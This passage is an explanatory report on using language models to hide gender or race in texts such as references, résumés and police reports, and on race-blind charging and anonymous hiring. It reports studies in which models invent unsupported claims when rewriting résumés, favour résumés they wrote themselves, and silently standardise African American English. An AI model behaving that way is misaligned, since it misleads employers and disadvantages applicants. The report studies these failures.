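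Rewriting does better than this because no reader can use a clue that has been removed. Staab and colleagues had other models guess the attribute from comments that GPT-4 had rewritten. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as GPT-4 for the first four rounds, but in the fifth their accuracy was about four percentage points higher. By then the rewrites had begun to exploit weaknesses specific to GPT-4.

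The protection also held against a somewhat newer model. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 43.9% of attributes from SynthPAI comments that GPT-4o had rewritten with the earlier loop, while GPT-4o guessed 41.9%. Models have improved a lot since then, and a rewritten post may stay online for years, so its author needs protection against models that do not exist yet. An employer who deletes applications after filling a job has less reason to worry about future models.

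A classifier retrained on rewritten text is a harder test, because it can learn patterns that the rewriter introduced. The dementia study suggests that much of the apparent protection may disappear under this test. Neither the Reddit experiment nor the TRACE experiments included such a classifier. They show that a model reading a single profile guesses less accurately after rewriting, but they do not show what a system trained on thousands of rewritten texts could learn.

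### Several texts by one author

Weak traces add up when a reader has several texts by the same person. Suppose a classifier can guess gender from one rewritten document with 55% accuracy, its scores for each gender follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the traces in different documents are independent. With *n* documents, its accuracy is Φ(0.126√*n*), which is 61% for the five documents in a job application and 90% for a hundred forum posts. The largest possible gap in acceptance rates between the genders rises from 10 percentage points to 22 and then 79. One person's documents share many of the same writing habits, so the increase will usually be smaller.

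Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, measured this effect for identity instead of gender. They took 250 users' Reddit posts about financial hardship and split each user's posts into two bundles. An attacker then had to match each user's two bundles. With eight unedited posts per bundle, the right user was always among the attacker's top eight candidates.

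The method generates several rewrites of each post and selects among them based on their effect on the whole bundle. The selection favors rewrites that make a user's two bundles less alike and each bundle more like those of other users. With one post per bundle, the correct user was among the top eight matches in 2.9% of cases, slightly below the 3.2% expected from guessing.

That protection weakened as the bundles grew. In a similar test on bundles of 16 blog posts, the attacker's top eight guesses included the right author 61.4% of the time. Two earlier methods, which rewrite each post separately, protected authors less well, with rates of 83.6% and 94.0%.

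The attacker in these tests used the same kind of style model that had guided the choice of rewrites, so Ma and colleagues also tried an independent attacker based on short sequences of characters or words. The task was to decide whether two bundles of posts came from the same Reddit user. With 16 posts per bundle, the attacker's AUC was 0.72 on their rewrites, compared with 0.84 and 0.90 on those of the earlier methods. Choosing rewrites jointly therefore helps against an attacker it was not designed for, but the rewrites still carry a clear signal of who wrote them.

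Their rewrites preserved the sentiment of about 84% of the Reddit posts. Changing the sentiment of roughly one post in six may be tolerable in a research collection, but not in job references. The researchers acknowledge that making each bundle resemble other people's also risks leading readers to attribute it to the wrong person.

### From privacy to fairness

The privacy experiments measure how often a guesser is right about an individual, and they count "cannot tell" as a success for the rewriting. Fairness also depends on patterns too weak to support a confident guess about anyone. Suppose the word "considerate" appears in 60% of rewritten references for women and 40% of those for men. A careful guesser would decline to guess any applicant's gender. But a screening model that favours the word could accept women and men at rates 20 percentage points apart, which would affect many people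 in a pool of 10,000 applicants.

The reverse can also happen. If ten references out of a thousand reveal the applicant's gender outright and the rest reveal nothing, the largest possible gap in acceptance rates is one percentage point. The average result would look excellent, but those ten applicants would have lost their privacy and could face discrimination from anyone who read their references.

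Privacy and fairness also call for different treatment of guesses based on stereotypes. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about shades of lipstick from which the loop had removed every direct sign that the writer was a woman. GPT-4 still guessed correctly from the topic, and the researchers were unsure whether to count the attribute as hidden. A privacy advocate might accept this, because the writer can plausibly deny the guess. For fairness, the attribute is not hidden, because a recruiter or a screening model can act on an uncertain guess.

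The comparison is also limited because the Reddit, SynthPAI and dementia experiments used online comments and descriptions of a picture, not job applications, and none tested methods for hiding race.

The loop is still useful when a single reader, such as a recruiter or a chatbot, judges one document from general knowledge. It finds indirect clues that a word list would miss, and its explanations let a person check each edit. Screening thousands of applications requires a different guesser that is retrained on the whole rewritten collection after every round and lists the words that still predict the attribute. On the American résumés, that list would soon include "forklift", and someone would have to decide whether the rewriter may remove it.

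## What rewriting changes besides the attribute

A language model that rewrites the nurse's reference to hide her gender also chooses every other word of the new version. The broadest evidence on whether such rewriting preserves content comes from studies of other tasks, in which people ask a model to polish an essay or tailor a résumé to a job advertisement. These studies show what models change without being asked, which is a good reason to look for the same changes in distilled text. They can't show how common the changes are there, because a request to impress an employer, unlike a request to hide gender, encourages embellishment.

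### A more uniform style

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues published the largest of these studies, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets, but the researchers used most of them only to track how people's writing changed over time. They had models rewrite about 10,400 texts.

In the main experiment on style, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The prompts were neutral, such as a request to rephrase the text. Each text's complexity score averaged five measures, including the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between related words in a sentence. Rewriting typically lowered the variance of these scores by 21% to 50%, but there were exceptions, such as a 23% rise when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of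 the abstracts.

Writing on Reddit, in local news and in research abstracts also became more uniform after ChatGPT's release. These trends are weaker evidence that language models caused the change. The abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT, and in local news the amount of AI-written text did not predict the decline in variety.

Rewriting can make style more uniform without reducing leakage. If a rewriter multiplied every complexity score by 0.7, the variance of the scores would fall by about half, but anyone who could use the scores to tell men's texts from women's could still do so after learning the new scale.

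Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps the core content. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts for similarity of meaning, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3. These results are reasonable evidence that rewriting preserves the gist, but weak evidence that it preserves individual facts. In one published example, a story's narrator struggles against leather straps around the wrists and legs, but the version from a prompt asking for concision mentions only "straps". Losing such details might be acceptable in fiction, but it would be a problem for a hospital if "children's ward" became "ward".

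*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found larger changes in meaning. Essays that people wrote with extensive help from a language model showed a "70% change" in stance, from taking a side to being neutral. The researchers also compared how people and three models revised the same essays in response to expert feedback. All three models moved the essays in the same direction, far from both the drafts and the human revisions.

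A shift toward a more neutral tone would particularly harm job references, because employers read them for the referee's opinion. Changing "I would hire her again tomorrow" to "the candidate would be a suitable employee" would keep the topic but lose most of the recommendation.

### What polishing hides about the writer

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could still predict the writers' traits after rewriting. The table gives the classifiers' average F1 scores. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of their advantage over random guessing remained.

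| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 61% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 53% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 48% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15% |

The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the average loss as six percentage points. The classifiers were not far above chance to begin with, so on average they lost about half of their advantage over chance. Ordinary polishing can therefore weaken clues to gender without any instruction to hide it. However, the classifiers were frozen, and retrained ones would probably have recovered more.

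The gender result comes from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, in a collection that goes back to the 1870s. Few women served in Congress until recent decades. Unless the men in the sample spoke in the same years as the women, old-fashioned language would have suggested that a speaker was male, and a model that modernised the language would have removed that clue. Résumés from one hiring round contain no such clue, so rewriting them could remove less gender information.

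Rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to label writers as older, male and Democratic. The shift was large for age and party and small for gender. Such a shift can occur even if the text loses no information about the attribute. If rewriting raised every speech's "male" score slightly, the classifier would label more women as male at its old cut-off, but the speeches' ranking by score would stay the same. The shift still matters if an employer's screening model keeps its old cut-offs.

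Rewriting reduced the gender difference in negative-emotion words more than the difference in social words. In the original speeches, women used more negative-emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations, and more social words, by 0.36. After rewriting, the differences were 0.09 and 0.28. One plausible reason is that social words are often part of a speech's subject, which the model tends to keep, whereas it can soften an angry phrase without changing the subject.

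Not every reported loss is convincing. Nature Asia lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that rewriting weakened, but the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. That small drop was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

Problems also arise when only some people's texts go through a model. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) simulated a reader who ranked people by the hostility of their messages after half of them had polished their messages with a small Llama model. Among the most hostile tenth of senders, the reader identified 73% of those who had not polished their messages but only 6% of those who had. Rankings by politeness also became less accurate as more people polished. An employer who compared rewritten references with untouched ones could make similar mistakes about praise, so it is safer to rewrite all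 of them with the same model and prompt.

### Invented content in résumés

The most worrying figures come from *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026). Three open-weight models rewrote real résumés to fit real job postings in eight occupations, using four prompting strategies and ten successive rewriting steps. The résumés and postings all predated ChatGPT. A check of every rewritten sentence against the original résumé flagged 37% to 74% as unsupported.

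The share of unsupported sentences can exaggerate how much of a text is false. In the nurse's rewritten reference, adding "calm under pressure" makes one of the three sentences unsupported, although nearly everything else is accurate. Even so, a claim like that could lead an employer to hire someone.

Pappalardo then ranked applicants by how similar their résumés were to the job posting, as a stand-in for automated screening. In a pool of 20, one rewriting step replaced more than half of the top five. A random reordering would replace 75% of them on average, so a single step changed the top five at least two-thirds as much as shuffling the applicants would.

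Replacing or removing the unsupported content undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in how well the résumés matched the posting, and most of the increase in similarity between competing résumés. Yet more than a third of the original top five did not regain their places, probably because similarity scores depend on wording as well as facts, so two accurate versions of the same résumé can score differently.

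Language models that screen résumés also respond to wording. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that they preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones, even when the content was of similar quality. This bias ranged from 67% to 82% across models. An employer who uses the same model to hide gender and to screen would therefore favor any applicant whose résumé the model had rewritten, which is another reason to treat all applicants alike.

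The changes in ranking show that rewriting the text can affect who gets an interview, even though the applicants are the same. The candidates who rose to the top aren't necessarily worse, because similarity to a job posting is a poor measure of who would do the job best.

### Why a topic classifier misses the damage

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues' topic classifier was still correct on about 95% of the product reviews after models had rewritten them. A similar test for résumés would measure how often a classifier can still identify the occupation, but invented content could even raise that score. If a model adds "skilled in patient triage" to a nurse's résumé, the classifier will be more certain that the applicant is a nurse, whether or not the claim is true.

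The larger problem is that an employer filling one post compares people with the same occupation. If a rewriter swapped the work histories of 20 nurses at random, every résumé would still clearly belong to a nurse, so the occupation score would be perfect, but the employer would interview the wrong people.

A high screening score is not good evidence that a rewritten CV has kept its content. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones despite lacking obvious information.

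### Whose style counts as neutral

An instruction to write neutrally doesn't specify what neutral writing is. In English, models usually default to the variety taught in schools. Linguists often call the U.S. version Standard American English, but *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) notes that it is also called White Mainstream English.

The question is most pressing for African American English (AAE), which *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes as a systematic variety with its own rules. For example, speakers can leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared tweets in AAE with versions in the standard variety. All six open-weight models favoured the standard version, even when the user was writing in AAE, and differences in grammar triggered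 this preference most strongly. The tweets may not represent how AAE speakers write in formal documents, and preferring a version is not the same as rewriting a reference. But a model with this preference will probably standardise dialect when it rewrites a text, even if nobody asks it to.

The case for standardising dialect is that it gives a clue to race and readers hold it against people. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites evidence that schools routinely assess AAE-speaking children against mainstream norms. Sourati and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Nature* which found that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. If the screener sees every application in the same variety, it can't penalise anyone for using another. Text distillation is meant to prevent this kind of penalty, and an applicant's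 grammar is not a qualification for most jobs.

The case against standardising is that it treats one group's usage as the default and everyone else's as a deviation to correct. Only writers who don't already use the favoured variety lose their voice, and the reader's prejudice remains. According to 2025 research cited in the same paper on conversational AAE, African American users find AI writing tools alienating both when the tools fail to recognise AAE and when they try to imitate it, so imitating the dialect is not an easy remedy.

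Standardising a text is easiest to defend when a screener needs only the facts, every application goes through the same process, and applicants can read and reject the result. It is hardest to defend for a personal essay, where the writer's voice is part of the content, or for a witness statement, where the exact words may matter to a court.

A screener who needs only the facts can still lose some of them when a model rewrites dialect, because dialect grammar carries meaning. If a referee writes of a nurse that "she be checking the charts", the "be" both marks the dialect and indicates a habit, so a correct translation is "she regularly checks the charts". A model that writes "she is checking the charts" instead turns praise for her care into a description of one moment.

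Prompting a model to respect dialect may not be enough. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, prompting reduced the models' preference for standard English less than activation steering did. Steering adjusts a model's internal state while it runs, so an employer can use it only with a model whose internals are accessible, which excludes most commercial chatbots.

### Checks a user can run

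The most useful check is to compare the rewrite with the original sentence by sentence, looking for both omissions and additions. Checking only that the new text is true would miss the change from a children's ward to "a hospital ward", because the less specific phrase is still accurate.

Part of this can be automated. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) uses a filter to reject a rewritten résumé if it omits a required fact or claims a job-relevant skill that the applicant's profile doesn't support. The filter accepted 505 of 510 versions. The researchers had built the résumés from structured profiles, so they already knew which facts to look for. For a real reference, someone has to list the facts first, and a filter that looks only for listed skills could miss an invented personality trait.

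Evaluators should then compare error rates across groups, since an acceptable average can hide a rewriter that mainly damages one group's texts. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues) found meaningful differences between demographic groups in résumé summaries written by language models. Invented wording can also signal gender, as it did in the English résumé experiment that Bot Mutiny describes.

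Unequal errors can arise even if the model is equally likely to introduce an error into each sentence it changes. Suppose that chance is 2%. If the model changes two sentences in a reference written in the standard variety, the chance of at least one error is 4%. If it changes 15 sentences in a reference written in AAE, the chance is 26%.

Detecting smaller differences takes many texts. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, a user needs about 430 texts from each group. For dialect, these texts should come from real speakers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites a study in which adding AAE features by rule lowered models' performance on reasoning tests much less than human-written AAE did. A test on artificial dialect could therefore miss many errors.

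The paraphrase control also works for rankings. An employer could rank 20 applicants from their original references, from paraphrases and from versions with gender removed. If paraphrasing pushes two applicants out of the top five and removing gender pushes out the same two, the instruction to hide gender probably didn't cause the change. A better instruction is then unlikely to help, but editing only the sentences that reveal gender might.

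The employer should also score the unchanged references twice, because Privacy International found that the same algorithm sometimes gave identical CVs different scores. If the top five changes between the two runs, the screener causes some of the displacement seen after rewriting.

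## Decisions made on text with the attribute hidden

Fairness depends on what people decide after reading a text, which leakage scores don't measure. Criminal prosecution in California provides a test, because state law now requires prosecutors to make a first decision on many cases without seeing anyone's stated race or name.

### Masked police reports in San Francisco

After an arrest, a prosecutor reads the police report and decides whether to charge the suspect. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, tested a program that masked five kinds of clue to race in these reports:

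- explicit mentions of race
- physical descriptions such as hair and eye colour
- names and nicknames
- neighbourhoods and street addresses
- the names of police officers, since a prosecutor may remember where an officer works

The program used word patterns, lists of local streets and software that recognises names. It replaced each clue with a label such as "Victim 1", so prosecutors could still follow who did what. It left a suspect's "black jacket" unchanged. It also kept people's sex, which can matter when a prosecutor judges whether both sides provoked a fight.

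On the first working morning after the suspect entered jail, a prosecutor read the masked report and the alleged offences, and recorded whether the office would probably file charges. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. Prosecutors who changed their minds had to explain why in writing.

San Francisco's district attorney introduced the system in 2019. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that the office stopped using it after a few months, and that the pandemic and changes in leadership prevented a fuller version.

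### Why the offence sets a floor

A prosecutor has to know the alleged offence, which is a clue to race if the police arrest different groups for different things. Suppose 60% of the cases against group A and 40% of those against group B are robberies, and the rest are burglaries. A reader sees one case from each group and has to say which is from A. If the offences differ, the reader picks the robbery, and otherwise tosses a coin. This strategy is right 60% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.60. Masking names and streets cannot reduce the best reader's AUC below 0.60, because the reader can still use the offence alone.

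Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated this floor with a model given only the alleged offences. They compared its performance with that of a team member who knew the county's reports and that of a classifier trained on about 400 masked cases. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the suspect was Black or white.

| Information used | Black suspect | White suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged offences only | 0.63 | 0.55 |
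| Masked report, expert judging single cases | 0.65 | not tested |
| Masked report, expert comparing two cases | 0.70 | not tested |
| Masked report, trained classifier | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Full file without the race entry | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The expert did not do significantly better than the offence model, so for a human reader the masking was close to the practical limit. The classifier did better than the offence model for Black suspects, with an AUC interval of 0.71 to 0.78 compared with 0.58 to 0.68. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance in each group, an AUC of 0.63 allows a gap in charging rates of up to 19 percentage points, and an AUC of 0.75 allows up to 37.

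The classifier also had the suspect's age and sex and details such as gang involvement, so the wording may not explain all of its advantage, but prosecutors saw those details too. The classifier averaged word embeddings, a method that missed much of the gender signal in American résumés, so a better method might find more. The Computational Policy Lab, the research group behind the program, describes the masking as "close to the theoretical limit", which fits the expert's result better than the classifier's.

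The program also missed some clues. The researchers marked 30 reports by hand and found 2,994 clues, about 100 per report. They state that the program masked 97% of these clues and that 93% of its maskings were correct. But the program masked 2,995 passages, almost the same number, so the two rates should be almost equal, and one of the rates is probably wrong. An average report would therefore still contain three to seven of the clues the program was supposed to mask.

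### What happened to charging rates

The table compares final charging rates for cases with and without a masked review, with 95% intervals. The researchers inferred Hispanic ethnicity from surnames.

| Suspect | Masked review | No masked review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% (44–60) | 56% (53–59) |
| Hispanic | 68% (59–76) | 51% (47–55) |
| White | 55% (45–64) | 49% (46–52) |
| Asian | 47% (21–72) | 53% (46–60) |
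| All | 57% (52–61) | 52% (50–54) |

Assignment was only partly random, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review. After adjusting for the offence, the suspect's record, the prosecutor and other factors, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no significant effect of masked review on charging. The odds of a charge were 0.9 times the odds without it, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4.

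The study describes the differences between the columns as generally small, but the difference for Hispanic suspects is 17 points. That difference lost statistical significance after adjustment, so it may reflect which cases went through masked review. But the study has too few cases to rule out a substantial rise or fall for any one group.

The office was also poorly suited to testing whether masking reduces bias. The researchers found no significant difference in charging rates between white suspects and Black or Hispanic suspects in otherwise similar cases during the six years before the pilot. If race was not affecting decisions, masking would not change charging rates, however well it hid race.

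Prosecutors could change the masked decision after seeing the full file, and did so in 144 of 416 cases (35%). They favoured charging in 68% of cases after reading the masked report, but in the end charged in only 57%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may be harsher toward a suspect without a name, or may expect the full file to contain more evidence than it does. Prosecutors may also have chosen "charge" when unsure, to avoid justifying a later change from dismissal to charge. The published figures do not break down the reversals by race, so they do not show whether any bias returned with the full file.

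### From "all means" to "direct means"

The first version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022) would have required prosecutors to remove "all means" of identifying the race of a suspect, victim or witness. An amendment in March kept that phrase, but it had become "direct means" by the time the governor signed the bill in September. The bill created section 741 of the Penal Code, which has applied to prosecutors since January 2025.

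The original wording was impossible to comply with, since even the offence can be used to guess race. The final wording requires much less than the San Francisco program did. According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), a decision on who should pay for the law, the state's guidelines define direct means of identifying race as stated race or ethnicity, first or last names, and skin colour or complexion. An office can therefore comply while leaving in proxies such as the street, the neighbourhood and the officer's name.

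Some offices mask, or may mask, more than the minimum. *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging* (Katz, 2025), a memo to prosecutors in Los Angeles County, lists addresses, language spoken and gang names among the masked content. GovTech's *Shifting to ‘Race-Blind’ Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys’ Technology* reports that Yolo County, which adopted the San Francisco approach in 2021, plans to consider masking cultural events such as quinceañeras, the parties many Latin American families hold for a girl's fifteenth birthday.

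The law also limits which decisions are blind. Prosecutors decide only whether to charge at the masked stage, then choose the specific charges after reading the full file. The most important decision could therefore be one that isn't blind. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of 36,659 people in the federal system that traced sentencing disparities between Black and white defendants mainly to prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences.

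Offices may also exclude whole classes of cases, including homicides, sex crimes, domestic violence, gang crimes and fights caught on video. They may exclude hate crimes because race is part of what the prosecutor has to prove. The San Bernardino County District Attorney also excludes identity theft and computer fraud.

Hiding a protected attribute cannot correct a rule that burdens one group more than another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of prosecutors who are more lenient about powder cocaine than about crack. Minorities make up a larger share of crack users than of powder users, so this policy would burden them more even if every prosecutor were blind to race.

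### Language models take over the masking

The Computational Policy Lab has since replaced its word patterns with a language model. Stanford Impact Labs' *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* explains that the aim was to handle the many ways police officers write. In the version Poggio described in July 2025, one model extracted the text from scanned documents, including handwriting, and GPT-4 then removed the clues to race. The whole process took one or two minutes per case.

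By then, 34 of California's 58 counties were using the lab's free tool. Others had bought commercial software or built their own. The city of Sacramento has secretaries mask reports by hand. A language model can recognise clues that nobody put on a list, such as a quinceañera. But the AUC figures from San Francisco are for the older program and may not hold for GPT-4 or a vendor's product.

The law requires only a method that "reasonably ensures correct redaction". The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024) mentions validating AI tools' safeguards against unauthorised access to sensitive information, not the accuracy of their redaction. An office could test the masking by repeating the San Francisco comparison on its own reports with a stronger classifier. It should also check that the model has left the rest of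 each report unchanged.

Compliance is uneven. In 2025, GovTech reported that San Francisco and Alameda counties had not fully implemented the law, that offices faced no penalty for this, and that the Attorney General's office did not know how many other counties had also failed to do so. San Francisco's obstacle was mostly money. Its District Attorney's *District Attorney Public Hearing Budget Presentation* (2025) includes a request for $1,290,896 for race-blind charging. Offices using the lab's tool told its researchers that blind review added about 20% to the time spent on a case.

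In August 2026, the Commission on State Mandates voted 6–0 that the state must reimburse cities and counties for the required work. The local governments that brought the claim put the statewide cost at $50 million. The decision gives offices less financial reason to delay, but no statewide audit appears to have established how many comply or how well their masking works.

### The randomised trial

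A much larger trial could answer questions that the San Francisco pilot left open. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), a trial registration with the same title as the earlier paper, describes a plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. The trial will test whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and everyone else. It will also examine whether blind review changes the overall charging rate and how much time it takes.

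The researchers calculated that the trial would have an 81% chance of detecting a change if prosecutors charge Black and Hispanic suspects 2.75 percentage points more often and blind review removes 90% of this gap. If the true gap is smaller, the trial will probably miss the change, so a null result would not prove that masking has no effect.

Blind review also changes how prosecutors reach a decision. They read the case twice, commit to a provisional decision and have to justify any reversal, all of which might reduce bias without any masking. The registration describes only two groups of cases. A third group, with the same two stages but unmasked reports, would separate the effect of this procedure from that of masking, much as the paraphrase control does for rewriting.

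The trial was due to start in January 2025. *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview with Chohlas-Wood published by Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, mentions possible sites in Missouri, Washington and California. Section 741 leaves California offices little room for a control group, so the sites in the other two states may be especially useful. Chohlas-Wood told Poggio that findings might appear in 2026, but none seem to have been published by early December.

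### How anonymous résumés hurt minority applicants in France

Hiding an attribute can harm the group it is meant to protect. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) showed this in a field experiment with the French public employment service. The service invited firms with vacancies to take part, then randomly chose which volunteering firms would receive résumés without names, addresses and other personal details.

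The researchers compared applicants from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods with all other applicants. With ordinary résumés, about one in ten of the first group got an interview, compared with one in eight of the others. With anonymous résumés, the rates were about one in 22 and one in six. Anonymity widened the gap from roughly 2.5 to 12 percentage points.

The firms chose to take part, which partly explains the result. Those that volunteered already treated minority applicants relatively well, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. Firms that discriminated against minorities might have become fairer with anonymous résumés, but they were less likely to volunteer.

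The other part concerns how employers interpret bad news in a résumé. Suppose a firm interviews anyone with at least a 40% chance of being a good worker. Among applicants who have been unemployed for a year, 30% of the majority are good workers, but 50% of the minority are, because other employers have unfairly turned them down. A firm that knows which group each applicant belongs to will interview the minority applicants and reject the rest. If minority applicants make up a fifth of these applicants and names are hidden, the firm sees a 34% chance for everyone and interviews nobody. This happens without any new prejudice, because hiding names removes the information that made a year of unemployment look less damaging for minority applicants.

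The same could happen in prosecution. Poggio reports that some public defenders want prosecutors to consider race as a mitigating factor. A suspect from a heavily policed neighbourhood may have a longer record than someone elsewhere who behaved the same way, and a prosecutor who cannot see the neighbourhood or the suspect's race has less reason to make allowances. Section 741 applies to every office, so it avoids the self-selection problem seen in France. The randomised trial is still exposed to that problem, because the offices that agree to let researchers examine their decisions may be the least biased.

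Anonymity backfired in the French study, but other research cited by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that anonymised résumés led to more interviews for minorities and women. That benefit disappeared once employers met the candidates. The effect of hiding an attribute depends on how the decision-maker was using it before.

### Models that consult a blinded copy

People who use a language model to make decisions can hide the attribute from it or tell it to ignore the attribute. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) tested the second option and found that models could not reproduce the decisions they would have made without knowing a person's race or gender. The instruction did not remove the bias and sometimes made it worse.

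Ignoring a known attribute is difficult because it requires an accurate estimate of how much the attribute has influenced the decision. Suppose a model recommends an applicant 60% of the time when her gender is hidden and 66% of the time when it is shown. To ignore her gender, the model must lower its rate by six percentage points. If it wrongly predicts that it is biased against women, it may raise the rate instead and end up further from 60%. People face the same problem, but they cannot check what they would have decided without knowing the attribute.

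A model can send the case, with race and gender removed, to a fresh copy of itself and adopt the copy's decision. Giving models access to such a copy made their decisions fairer.

This is nearly the same procedure as race-blind charging, with a first decision based on masked text and a second based on full information. It also leaves a similar record. If the copy recommends an interview based on the masked text and the model then rejects the applicant, anyone who reads the log can see the change and ask for a reason.

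In self-blinding, a model removes the protected attribute from a case and sends the case to a copy of itself. If the model deletes "she" but leaves in the name of a women's college, the copy may still infer the applicant's gender and respond to it. In that case, its answer will look neutral but won't be. Self-blinding therefore stops the copy from using a stated attribute, but not from using proxies for it. An employer could check the text sent to the copy with an attribute classifier, as it would any other rewritten text.

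### Correcting the decisions instead

Another approach, called post-processing, leaves the text unchanged and uses group membership to adjust the decisions afterwards. In the earlier example, where 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B are qualified, suppose a screening model reads the full applications and ranks everyone correctly within each group. An employer who wants demographic parity can accept the top half of each group, which keeps the average error at 10%, the minimum that parity allows.

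It would be hard to match that result by rewriting the text, because the rewrite has to hide the licence or whatever else separates qualified people from unqualified ones. Post-processing keeps that information and makes its drawback visible, as two cut-off scores that anyone can compare. Proxies also matter less, because post-processing corrects the decisions themselves, whatever clues led to them.

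The method needs scores, which can be hard to get from closed models, commercial systems that customers cannot inspect or retrain. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, prompt the model for the probabilities of its possible answers, then use them to train a small separate classifier that meets a chosen fairness condition. An employer could do the same if the company selling the model reveals the probabilities. If the model returns only "yes" or "no", many applicants will be tied, and the employer will have to break the ties at random or by some other rule.

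Post-processing also needs group labels, which many organisations lack, and guessing them from names would introduce errors and draw objections. A cut-off based on a group of only 20 applicants may also be far from the right one for next year's applicants.

The legal obstacles are more serious. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Accepting the top half of each group would break this rule if a court treated the model's score as a test. Removing gender from every application is easier to defend, even when it is less accurate, because it treats all applicants alike on its face.

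Requiring prosecutors to have stronger evidence to charge members of one race than another would conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention a proposal along these lines, which would make Black suspects' share of drug enforcement match their actual share of drug offences. They raise it as a reason to ask whether blindness is the right goal, and do not suggest that a district attorney could simply adopt it.

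### Whether hiding makes discrimination harder to find

If an office deleted race from its records, neither it nor anyone else could calculate its charging rates by race. The office can instead hide race from the person who decides and keep it in a separate file for auditors. Section 741 follows this approach. It requires prosecutors to record every reversal between the two stages and the reason for it, and counties to make data from the process available for research.

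These records could make discrimination easier to detect because they show two decisions by the same prosecutor on the same case. Ordinarily, an auditor sees only the final decision and has to work out whether two suspects' cases were alike. With both decisions, the auditor can check whether reversals go against one group more often. New evidence at the second stage could still explain a difference, but the auditor can start by examining the written reasons.

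According to the Commission on State Mandates' summary of the guidelines, the required data include suspects' race for reversed decisions and failed reviews. However, if a county records race only for those cases, it cannot compare how often prosecutors reverse decisions for different racial groups. Suppose prosecutors first decide not to charge 500 people, then charge 100 of them after reading the full file, and 60 of the 100 are Black. If 300 of the original 500 were Black, prosecutors reversed 20% of decisions for both Black suspects and others. If only 150 were Black, they reversed 40% of decisions for Black suspects and 11% for others. An auditor who knows the race of only the 100 people charged cannot tell which of these happened.

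Failed masking can distort the comparison too. According to Route Fifty's *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (2021), Yolo County dropped cases from the programme when a name or neighbourhood was left unmasked. If the software misses unusual names more often, people with those names will get fewer blind reviews, and an audit of only the successfully masked cases will leave out the people whose cases were dropped. An auditor should therefore compare everyone whose case was eligible, whether or not the masking worked.

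Outsiders may also struggle to obtain the records. Prosecutors disclose reversals only on request, and only after sentencing or after dropping all the charges. In its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), the ACLU of Northern California asked a court to enforce a public-records request to the Santa Clara County district attorney. Such records matter more now that California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants use statistics to challenge a charge or conviction. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues explain that under the older federal standard, Black defendants who suspect selective prosecution can demand the evidence only after showing that prosecutors spared people in similar situations.

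Poggio also reports a concern that blind charging could hinder reforms that depend on recognising racial disparities. A prosecutor's office could cite its masked reports as proof of fairness, even if the masking left in the neighbourhood or prosecutors reversed a third of their blind decisions. Publishing charging and reversal rates by race, along with the AUC of a classifier that predicts race from the masked reports, would let the public check that claim.
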